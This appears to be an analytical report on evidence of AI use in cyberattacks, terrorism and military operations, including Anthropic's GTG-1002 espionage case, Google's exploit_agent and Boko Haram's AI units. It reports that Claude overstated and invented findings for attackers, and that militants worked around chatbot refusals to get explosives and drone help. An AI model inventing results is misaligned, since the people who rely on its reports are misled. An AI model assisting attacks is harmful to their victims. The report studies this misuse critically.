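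If staff time limits a spy agency, staff who do only 10 to 20% of the work on each operation can run five to ten times as many. That is an upper limit, because the share of effort doesn't measure how much each task mattered. Choosing the right target may take a few minutes and matter more than hours of searching. Claude also created work for the operators, who had to check its results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors came from a 2025 model, so they are weak evidence that attackers would have the same difficulty now.

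If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. Nobody knows how many it would have got into without Claude. The group was well funded and professional and relied mostly on standard security programs that anyone can download, so it could probably have mounted a similar campaign with more people and more time. The case is therefore evidence that Claude saved the group skilled labour.

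Anthropic also argues that less experienced groups can now potentially run attacks on this scale. The GTG-1002 case can't establish this, because professionals designed the system that kept Claude on task. Anthropic reasons that others could copy the system because its parts were cheap and the group's own work was mainly connecting them. Within a year, free software that did much of this connecting was widely used.

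The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, wrote that GTG-1002 "targeted the code behind the company's Claude AI tools", but Anthropic's report doesn't say this. The group used a product called Claude Code to attack other organisations, and someone probably misread the product's name. The mistake makes spying on other organisations with Claude look like an attempt to steal Claude from Anthropic, which would be a different threat.

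### Google's reports from February to September 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reports on attackers' use of AI every few months. It can draw on records from Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's team for investigating break-ins, so it sometimes sees both the attacker's requests and the victim's network. In February 2026, it mostly described attackers using AI to work faster when researching victims, writing deceptive messages and developing malicious software.

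The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.) Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini.

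Google's evidence was mostly the code, which read like a textbook example, with long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at noticing and conventional scanning software tends to miss. That makes it more likely that AI found the flaw, though people also find such errors by reading code.

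The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password, and Google says its early discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably also hindered its use. The case is therefore evidence that AI helped criminals obtain a rare and valuable tool, but not that they did any damage with it. TweakTown's *Google finds hackers using AI to discover and develop a zero-day exploit* reports that John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, thought there were probably other such cases.

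*Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the exploit to groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google attributed it to criminals. It discussed Chinese and North Korean groups separately, as attackers interested in using AI to find flaws, and linked suspected Russian groups to malicious software padded with AI-written decoy code. The OECD entry carries a label stating that AI generated its text and a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The AI seems to have merged separate findings from one document.

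The entry also dropped Google's hedges. Google wrote that AI had supported the criminals' work and that Google may have prevented the attack. The entry claimed that AI systems had "autonomously developed and tested attack scripts" and that the attack had been thwarted. The wrong attribution does the most harm to an assessment. Governments can already pay specialists to find zero-days, so a state-backed exploit would be weak evidence that AI had given anyone a new ability, while criminals getting one with AI's help is stronger evidence. Other articles that repeat the claim add no evidence, since they all depend on Google's report.

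Google's September report found a gradual change. According to SecurityBrief Asia, attackers were testing teams of AI agents, but Google had not yet seen them use a fully autonomous system to exploit zero-days in real attacks. ITPro reports that one attacker, using a coding chatbot and prepared instructions, took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. CyberInsider describes a server on which an AI system was organising more than 23,800 stolen passwords and other secrets. It also describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that tried to build its own agent for exploring networks but never finished it. State backing evidently doesn't guarantee success with AI, and simple theft requires much less of the software than spying does.

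### The "first fully automated" attack

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The main evidence was a system that Google's researchers found on a server its owner had left exposed, and which they named exploit_agent. When a software maker issued an update, exploit_agent compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and tried it on computers that didn't yet have the update.

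Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that AI ran the whole attack with no person involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google covers only two stages of an attack. It describes the first known use of AI tools for "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody directing them. Somebody still set the system up, and somebody may have used the other programs on the server, which included tools for guessing passwords and exploring networks.

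"Discovery" here also means only finding flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed, since those were the ones exploit_agent looked for. Google's September statement that it had seen no autonomous exploitation of zero-days could therefore still have been true in November. The advance was in how quickly attackers could exploit known flaws. Suppose an organisation takes ten days to install an update, and attackers used to need twenty days to work out an exploit. The organisation was safe, but if AI cuts the twenty days to one, it is exposed for nine days. Little changes for organisations that install updates within hours, or for those that never install them, which were already exposed.

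Google found victims' data on the server, so the operation seems to have had some success. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google called the attackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, but it did not name a group or government. The comments are only fairly good evidence that the attackers speak Russian, since people can copy code that others have commented or plant comments to mislead. By the next day, *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (Stevenson, 2026) had attributed the attack to Russian bots, though Google had described Russian-speaking people. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*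 (Riley, 2026) was closer to Google's finding.

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) that Google expected fairly simple attacks with little or no human involvement within three months, and complex ones within six. This forecast is more cautious than Google's slogan, which implies that the era of such attacks has already arrived. Google presumably regards exploit_agent as an early example of something it expects to become common.

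Companies that report attacks also have products to sell. Google's web page *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes one of its security products, and Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that defenders need Claude. Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down its own product's role in an attack, because customers may not like hearing that spies used it. Google was quick to say that the May exploit had probably not come from Gemini. Readers can give more weight to details that don't suit the company, such as Google's report that some AI-written exploits failed and Anthropic's that Claude invented results.

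Google's researchers found that automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to detect. This is a serious problem for spies who want to stay in a network for years, but a minor one for a thief who needs a single afternoon. Investigators catch the most detectable attacks first, so the known cases may make AI look less stealthy than it can be when used carefully. exploit_agent used models on its operators' own computers alongside commercial ones, so no provider could have monitored all of its activity.

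### The FBI's warning

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it to, so the term does not indicate how capable the software is.

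Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents carry out a simulated attack so that an organisation can test its own defences. Attackers began using it within weeks of its release in July. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the FBI does not name victims or give a number of incidents, and that in the campaigns documented so far people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The FBI's phrase "largely automated" describes these campaigns better than "autonomous".

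The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American government networks, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools of this kind, but it didn't separate attempts from break-ins. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that attackers use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. Hultquist said much the same of Google's cases, in which attackers mostly went after "known, unfixed issues". The two organisations agree on this even though they have different interests, and the point does little to help sell new products.

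An earlier FBI alert, from 13 November, makes the strongest claim about unskilled attackers. It says ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once, according to the text reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The alert cites financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, but doesn't describe the attackers' skill.

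Government warnings are not always independent of company reports. The FBI wrote in its November alert that some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Microsoft had published the same figure in October about one Chinese-aligned group, and the FBI's text has a reference note at that point, so the two reports probably describe the same observation. CISA's statement is better corroboration, because the agency says it responded to incidents itself.

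### A test of the alarm

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, allow a comparison between feared attacks and what happened. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026. A published fix helps attackers find the flaw, and systems like exploit_agent automate that work, so there was good reason to fear mass attacks on websites that had not yet updated.

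Conditions were close to ideal for attackers with AI, because anyone could read the code before and after the fix and there were millions of possible victims. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. His article, published nearly four weeks after the fixes, mentions no wave of successful break-ins through the two flaws.

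The episode gives some reason to doubt that AI leads to a wave of break-ins within days of every published fix. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI helps attackers write exploits, since a few of the hundreds may have worked. The number of failed exploits is also a poor measure of danger, because a single working one can be copied. A short news article may leave out some break-ins, including any that nobody had yet noticed.

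Hundreds of bad exploits still slow defenders down, because defenders have to work out which ones are real during the days when they have the least time.

Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the technology failures of November 2026 to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident. Several news reports mentioned the failures alongside the warnings about AI.

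### Frequency, speed and losses

The best figures on frequency are counts of zero-days that attackers have used. Google recorded an average of eight a month in 2025, eleven a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 in August 2026. If discoveries came independently at eleven a month, fewer than one month in 400 would bring 22 or more. This calculation exaggerates how unusual August was, because one group may use several flaws together and the highest month in a year always looks striking. The rise from 2025 still seems too large to ignore.

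Google's total doesn't show whether AI caused the increase, because it covers every zero-day that Google knows attackers exploited, regardless of how the flaw was found. Defenders now also use AI to search for intrusions, so they may be noticing attacks they would once have missed. The flaw behind the May exploit is the only one of these that Google has tied to AI in such detail.

Lists of attackers can also grow for reasons other than a rise in the number of attackers. A research catalogue tags Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 groups, whereas the 2025 report concerned one. The company may have faced more attackers, hired more investigators or decided to describe more cases in one document.

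Counts of the tools are also hard to interpret. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the withdrawal, so taking the original down didn't stop copies from spreading. But security staff and researchers also run the program. The FBI's alert gave a much lower figure of just over 1,600 for early November, probably because the larger number is a total for nearly six months.

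Campaign totals are more useful when they give both the number of targets and the number of successes, which few do.

| Campaign | Reported by | Targets | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malicious software planted at nine |
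| Storm-0940, October 2026 | Microsoft | Attempted logins to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems | Access to some customers' systems, no total |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google | Mainly French websites | Stolen data on the server, no total |

Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are companies' names for Chinese or Chinese-aligned groups, and both used ARTEX. Vapor Panda's success rate was at most 4.5%, about a third of GTG-1002's if "a handful" means four or five, yet it got into about twice as many organisations. The comparison is rough because the companies define success differently. When people, attempts and chances are multiplied together, a lower chance per attempt doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks if attempts rise faster than the chance falls. But a headline that gives only the 2,250 attempted logins could make a campaign look far more destructive than it was.

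The figures on speed describe the fastest cases. Storm-0940 gained privileged access in under three hours in several of its attacks, and the credential thief in Google's September report completed a whole campaign in under six. Neither source reports how long the same people would have taken without AI. Attacks this fast are a problem for defenders either way, because one that starts after security staff go home can be over before anyone looks at an alert. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let software cut off a compromised account automatically.

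The evidence on financial losses is the weakest part of the record. Some attackers break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI at the owners' expense, and Matthews reports that victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, $1 million in total. These thieves wanted access to AI and also used it as a tool. The practice also makes account bans less effective, since a criminal who loses one stolen account can use another. The figures come from individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI has added to the total cost of computer crime. That would require knowing which attacks would not have happened without AI.

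### Who has gained

Skilled groups have gained speed and volume. Anthropic found that Claude carried out most of an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Microsoft and CrowdStrike caught two groups using the same AI tool against hundreds or thousands of targets. Google saw another state-linked group send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws, which it judged would be impractical without AI. In 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network. That forecast now looks too low, since Claude was doing this work for GTG-1002 before the forecast period ended.

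The recorded cases give less evidence about whether skilled groups now succeed where they used to fail. According to TechSpot, FBI official Cynthia Kaiser said in 2025 that Chinese state groups used AI at every stage of an attack, which made them faster and more efficient but not always successful. The later cases fit that description on a larger scale. They mostly involve ordinary weaknesses, which states already had the people and money to exploit. The main exception among skilled attackers is the criminals' zero-day. It might have been beyond them without AI, and they may never have managed to use it.

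Trials and tests provide stronger evidence than recorded cases that AI makes unskilled attackers more capable. RAND's researchers showed that agents could complete practice attacks with almost no expert guidance, and free tools such as ARTEX make similar agents available to anyone. The FBI says that people with minimal expertise can now run complex operations. But confirming this from a case would require knowing who the attackers were and what they could already do. The most detailed cases involve states or experienced criminals, and the six-hour credential theft could have been the work of either a beginner or a professional.

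AI has probably helped weak attackers most against organisations that leave known flaws unfixed. Exploits for those flaws often exist already, the victim may not be monitoring for obvious signs of an attack, and an agent that fails on 95 out of 100 networks can still get into five. Getting into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed is harder, and the groups known to have done it with AI were led by professionals.

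## Recorded use by terrorist groups and lone attackers

Terrorists leave fewer traces of their use of AI than computer attackers do. Until 2026, most of what researchers knew came from material that extremists and their supporters posted online, which made propaganda look like the main use. The best evidence of other uses now comes from one set of interviews in Nigeria and from what police and prosecutors have disclosed about a few attacks by individuals.

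### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency in Nigeria and the neighbouring Lake Chad Basin. The conflict there has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS), which does not. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of how both factions use general-purpose models.

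Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the fullest public summary of the study. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, says the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Such people rarely talk to outsiders. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and still had to build up trust, she explains in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 article that MCAC, a Maryland security centre, republished.

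Sources differ on when the study's interviews took place. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she did them in summer 2025 and early 2026. They mostly describe events in 2023 and 2024, though eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former fighter could speak about 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says the interviews took place from 2023 to 2025. Those dates make the testimony seem closer to the events than it was, since some interviewees were recalling what had happened two or three years earlier.

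According to the interviewees, both factions set up specialist AI units of five to 20 people. Members asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. With help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria, they also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits by foreign trainers between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that armed groups pass AI skills to each other through the channels they already used to share knowledge of weapons and tactics.

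Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the models themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the AI unit and got answers back. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast discussion, Juelich explains that the factions rely heavily on coercion, don't trust their foot soldiers, and also restrict their access to phones and the internet.

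The interviewees reported using AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, they asked for help with planning, captured weapons and improving explosive devices. During operations they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they asked why an attack had failed. They also used the models for logistics and to keep their activities secret. The models sometimes refused, but members with training described the restrictions as manageable, much as GAO's investigators found.

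Boko Haram's units differ from the users in most trials. Active Site's beginners worked alone, whereas the units could share what they learned, call on a trainer and keep trying for months. Trials of isolated novices may therefore be a poor guide to what an organised group gets from the same model, even one whose members start with no more technical education.

Models also gave the units false information, and they learned to check it. Some members died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a model's instructions. Juelich couldn't establish whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. SecureBio and RAND could separate those two causes in Active Site's trial because the participants kept notebooks, but no such records exist for the camps. The former members thought the units' main limitation was a shortage of people with technical expertise.

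### How far to trust the interviews

The study has 27 witnesses, not 57. Interviewing someone twice can reveal changes in their story, but a person can also be consistently mistaken. The 27 are also not fully independent, since people who attended the same training session may have come away with the same inflated idea of what AI could do. The agreement between the factions is better evidence, because they are rivals with different trainers and it is harder to explain as a story that spread within one camp.

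Memory is less reliable for details than for the general picture. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander vividly remembers a workshop where visitors demonstrated chatbots on a big screen, but can place it only in 2023 or 2024. He is unlikely to have invented the workshop. But models improved a great deal over those two years, so nobody can tell which generation of model he saw or how much it could have helped.

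Former members might also exaggerate. A commander may want to seem important, or may prefer to credit AI for improvements he helped make to a bomb. The foreign trainers also had reason to impress their hosts. But someone who describes helping to plan attacks is admitting to serious crimes, and several accounts are unflattering, including those about failed experiments and wasted lives.

The interviewees were also people who had left the group and agreed to talk. Their accounts can show that a practice existed but not how common it was, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of Boko Haram's attacks involved AI.

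Operational records could settle much of this. A dated chat log, matched to a known attack and to fragments of the device, would show what somebody asked and whether the group used the answer. Nobody has published such a record for Boko Haram. AI companies may hold some, but their public replies have been general. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that their systems refuse dangerous requests and they act against misuse, but neither confirmed nor disputed particular accounts. Other replies stressed that safeguards had improved since 2024, which may be true but doesn't help to check what happened then.

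Graig Klein of Leiden University, an outside expert, told France 24 that the interviews support his research. Another outside expert, the national security specialist Rebecca Hersman, said that terrorist organisations in her research also used AI for practical support, such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic guidance on bombs. But she called interviews imperfect evidence on their own, and has proposed a centre where officials and companies could combine them with classified intelligence and account data. Klein and Hersman corroborate the general pattern of use, but not specific claims such as the one that AI made Boko Haram's bombs more powerful.

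No published study seems to contradict Juelich's. The disagreement is mainly about how large the effect is and how many groups have made similar progress. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, told the same podcast that al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, seems to be somewhat behind Boko Haram. American air strikes have made its leaders wary of phones and the internet, and the group is already busy learning to use drones. Somalia's government has installed AI-assisted cameras that track vehicles in Mogadishu, which has made car bombings there harder.

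Juelich expects training like ISWAP's has probably reached other branches of Islamic State, because the network spreads technical skills among its provinces. Al-Shabaab belongs to al-Qaeda, so it isn't a counterexample. But the prediction is based on how Islamic State is organised, and the detailed evidence so far comes from one country.

### What the group gained

Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. In a passage of her report quoted by ASIS International, she describes complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This means that a group needs several improvements at once, but she doesn't say there whether the group could have got them without AI.

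Some of the accounts include what the group did before it had AI, which gives a rough baseline.

| Reported use | Before AI | Reported change | Main doubt about the size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding captured weapons | Members asked contacts abroad and waited for a reply or a visit | Answers arrived at once | Nobody recorded how long the delays had been |
| Planning attacks | Commanders relied on experience and large numbers | Smaller, better-coordinated units | Small units lose fewer people whatever their tactics |
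| Improving explosives | Members learned by trial and error | More powerful devices | Nobody published measurements, and some experimenters died |
| Arming drones | Members tried for a long time, using the internet and foreign help | They succeeded after AI gave specific answers | The earlier help may have done much of the work |

The reported change involving captured weapons is the easiest to believe, because it requires no secret information from the model. The group already had experts it could ask, but they were far away and slow to answer. AI saved time, and an insurgency that relies on what it captures could often benefit from that.

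The evidence on tactics is weaker. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. A force of 20 can lose at most 20 men, so casualties would fall even if the advice did nothing to improve the group's fighting. To show a gain, someone would have to compare what the large and small attacks achieved relative to the number of fighters lost.

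Armed drones are the study's closest example of a new capability. Juelich says that AI played a crucial part in ISWAP's drone work after other sources had failed to solve the problem. She argues that analysts set the bar too high when they count a capability as new only if no armed group has had it before, since armed drones were new to ISWAP. Her broader definition is reasonable from the viewpoint of someone defending a Nigerian base. But al-Shabaab has been acquiring drone skills through human instructors from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. ISWAP had foreign trainers too, so it might have developed armed drones later without AI.

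Attackers still needed practice even when the information was good enough. ISWAP members used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt that would get them past the defences around military bases. According to The Decoder, eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the stunt. The insurgency was willing to accept these deaths because it had plenty of recruits and little regard for their lives, but a lone attacker's plot would end with the first fatal mistake.

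Bacon estimates the gains from AI at 5% or 10% in some activities of some groups, perhaps 20% at most. These are an expert's impressions, not measurements. If they are about right, small gains can still compound over the steps of an attack. A group that became 10% more likely to succeed at each of five independent steps would succeed about 1.6 times as often overall. A gain of 5% at each step would make that about 1.3 times, and a gain of 20% about 2.5 times. The effect would be smaller if the group was already good at some of the steps, as an insurgency that has fought for more than fifteen years probably is.

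Nobody can tell from the course of the war whether AI made Boko Haram stronger. Juelich points out that a group's gains may have many causes. Boko Haram also gained foreign trainers and captured equipment in the years it adopted AI. Both of its factions adopted AI, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other, and Al-Shabaab would be a poor comparison because of the air strikes.

### When AI makes a difference to an attack

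Investigators who find a chatbot on an attacker's phone have learned only that the attacker used one. To show that it made a difference, they would need evidence on four further points:

1. **The answer.** The attacker asked for something relevant before the attack, and the model supplied it.
2. **Its use.** The attacker acted on the answer. A device that matches the advice is evidence of this, and one that departs from it is evidence against.
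3. **The alternative.** The attacker couldn't easily have got the same help from a search engine, a manual or another person.
4. **The outcome.** Without the answer, the attack would have been less likely, later or less harmful.

A chat log can establish the first point, and forensic work can often establish the second. An investigator can test the third by running equivalent searches, as Tech Against Terrorism did when it scored chatbots' answers. Ideally, the searches would cover only sources available at the time, and someone with the attacker's level of knowledge would run them, since an expert would find the material too easily.

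The fourth point is usually the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun the attack without the chatbot. The best clue is an earlier failure. If someone tried for months to solve a problem, gave up, asked a chatbot and solved it the next day, the chatbot probably mattered. ISWAP's account of its drones follows this pattern, though it depends on memory. The chatbot probably didn't matter if the attacker already had the skill and the materials.

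An attack can meet the fourth condition without meeting the third if the chatbot's main effect is to keep the attacker from giving up, as Klempner and Hadley suggest it can be. The attacker might have found every fact elsewhere and still abandoned the plan without the chatbot. A log would be evidence of this if it showed the user wavering and then returning to the plan after an encouraging reply, but not if it showed only a list of technical questions.

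### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented vehicle that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, firearms and the law on buying some of what he wanted. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers repeated information already on the internet and included warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

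The police account shows that Livelsberger asked ChatGPT relevant questions. His years of military training make it plausible that a search would have served him equally well, as OpenAI says, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but the public evidence gives little reason to think that without it he would have abandoned the plan or caused a smaller explosion.

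AI was more directly linked to the weapon in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, died, and four other people were injured. Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with helping him. In their complaint, they alleged that Park had sent Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical used to make explosives. They also cited records from an AI chat application as showing that Bartkus had used it to research explosives.

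If the complaint is right, Bartkus had a human accomplice who supplied materials and shared his interest in the subject, so it is difficult to credit the chatbot with the result. The chatbot may have helped him turn the chemical into a working bomb, or it may only have repeated what he already knew from Park or the internet. The public account describes what he researched but doesn't show whether the answers changed what he built. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested the evidence.

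It is even harder to show that AI made an organised cell more capable. The car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025 killed more than a dozen people. Indian investigators linked it to a network that included doctors, and police had just seized about 2,900 kilograms of explosives and bomb-making material. A group like this has educated members, money and suppliers. A chat log from one member's phone would show that the member consulted AI, but to show that the attack depended on it, investigators would need evidence of something the network had tried and failed to do before using AI.

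All three attacks used familiar kinds of weapons, as Byman and Subrahmanian would predict from terrorists' preference for proven methods. Manuals, videos and experienced people already offered much of the help that a chatbot could give with such weapons, so AI would have to be much better than those sources to change the outcome.

### Counting cases and deaths

In a review summarised by Small Wars Journal, the analysts Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. The plotters used AI to learn faster, plan, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance. Small Wars Journal concludes from this review and Juelich's study that terrorist groups are "automating" planning and decision-making. That goes beyond the evidence it describes, in which people ask AI questions and decide what to do with the answers.

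The number of AI-linked attacks can rise even if AI's effect on attacks doesn't. Suppose that 40 people carry out attacks each year, and that the share of the population using chatbots grows from 10% to 50%. If attackers use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, the number of AI-linked attacks rises from four to 20, even though AI hasn't caused any of them. Police have also learned to look for chat logs, so they will find AI use in cases where they might once have missed it.

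Deaths are even easier to misread. The number that matters is:

deaths caused by AI = deaths that occurred − deaths that would have occurred without AI

Suppose that ten attacks by people who used AI kill 40 victims. If eight of the attacks, with 34 deaths, would have happened in the same way without AI, and the other two would have failed, then AI accounts for six deaths. A headline figure of 40 would exaggerate the effect almost sevenfold. Las Vegas is an extreme example, because the only death was the attacker's, from a gunshot wound. A database can accurately list that death under "AI-linked attacks" even though AI didn't cause it.

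A count of completed attacks linked to AI leaves out plots that collapsed because a model gave bad advice or because a company reported the user to the police. It also leaves out attacks in which AI mattered but investigators never recovered the conversation. Such a count is especially likely to miss deaths in an insurgency. If AI made some of Boko Haram's bombs more powerful, as former members say, the war's casualty figures include the extra victims, but nobody can tell which deaths those were.

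For the same reason, tallies of cases and deaths, such as Tech Against Terrorism's, can show how often AI turns up in terrorism but not how much harm it adds. They are still useful for finding cases to examine. The organisation's benchmark uses prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. This makes its questions more realistic, but it doesn't show that the answers contributed to the attacks.

Overall trends don't show an effect of AI either. The *Global Terrorism Index*, a yearly count by the Institute for Economics and Peace, recorded 7,555 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024, 13% fewer than the year before. Attacks in Western countries rose from 32 to 52. Chatbot use was growing both in the West and worldwide, so attributing the Western increase to AI would require explaining why deaths still fell globally. Wars, crackdowns and the fortunes of a few large groups affect these totals far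 more than a 10% or 20% gain in some groups' efficiency would.

Such a gain would be hard to detect even if nothing else changed. In a country or region that averages 50 attacks a year, chance alone would produce totals between about 36 and 64 in most years. A rise of a fifth, to 60, falls within that range. Stable totals are therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference, though they count against claims that it has already transformed terrorism.

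### Chemical and biological weapons

No known public case shows AI enabling a chemical or biological attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come. Two Boko Haram factions had trained AI units, outside help and an interest in mass-casualty weapons, but their reported use of AI remained conventional, and ADF Magazine reports that neither has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

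The models Boko Haram used were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can do much more. The evidence shows that older chatbots weren't enough for this group to obtain a biological weapon, but it can't show whether current ones would be enough or how hard the group tried. Juelich says that leaders had discussed biological weapons but that these seemed out of reach. She considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger now.

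Juelich also reports from her interviews that Boko Haram's leaders disagreed about releasing a biological weapon but not about acquiring one, and she warns that a group might want one for leverage. This complicates the argument, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) repeats, that groups with local supporters hold back from such weapons. The need for local support would then do more to prevent an attack than to prevent preparations for one.

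## What armed forces and intelligence services gain

Armed forces and intelligence services already employ specialists whom most other attackers lack. An air force that wants to know how a radar works can ask its own engineers, so a chatbot's explanation adds little. But these specialists have more work than they can do. Drones record more video than analysts can watch, and intercepted calls wait for translators. General-purpose AI could help a state do this work faster or do more of it. It could also discover something the state's experts had not, which would matter more but is much harder.

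A state's baseline therefore includes its staff, its satellites and its older software. That software often includes AI of a different kind from models like Claude, and many accounts of "AI warfare" confuse the two.

### Software built for one job

When jamming cuts the radio link to a Ukrainian attack drone, a small program that recognises the target in the camera image can steer it for the last part of its flight. Russia uses similar software. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. No comparable public figure exists for language models used in battle.

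Israel's best-known military AI systems are also specialised, so they are not evidence about general-purpose models. According to the Israeli magazine +972, a system called Lavender scored how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and another, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

### Claude and the Maven system

The American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, contains both kinds of AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a 2017 project that used AI to help analyse drone video. Maven now puts drone footage, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Specialised vision models mark possible targets, another algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit them, and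 a user can order the strike from the same screen.

Maven's language features came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude then supplied these features, which let people ask questions about documents in ordinary English or request possible courses of action. A former technology chief of the project said that language models could also search thousands of the vision models' detections for patterns over time. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow.

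Anthropic and the Pentagon, the two sides of a bitter dispute, both confirm that the Pentagon used Claude for serious work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as uses. The Pentagon, which was trying to remove Claude, argued in court that the model's integration into its systems was a security risk.

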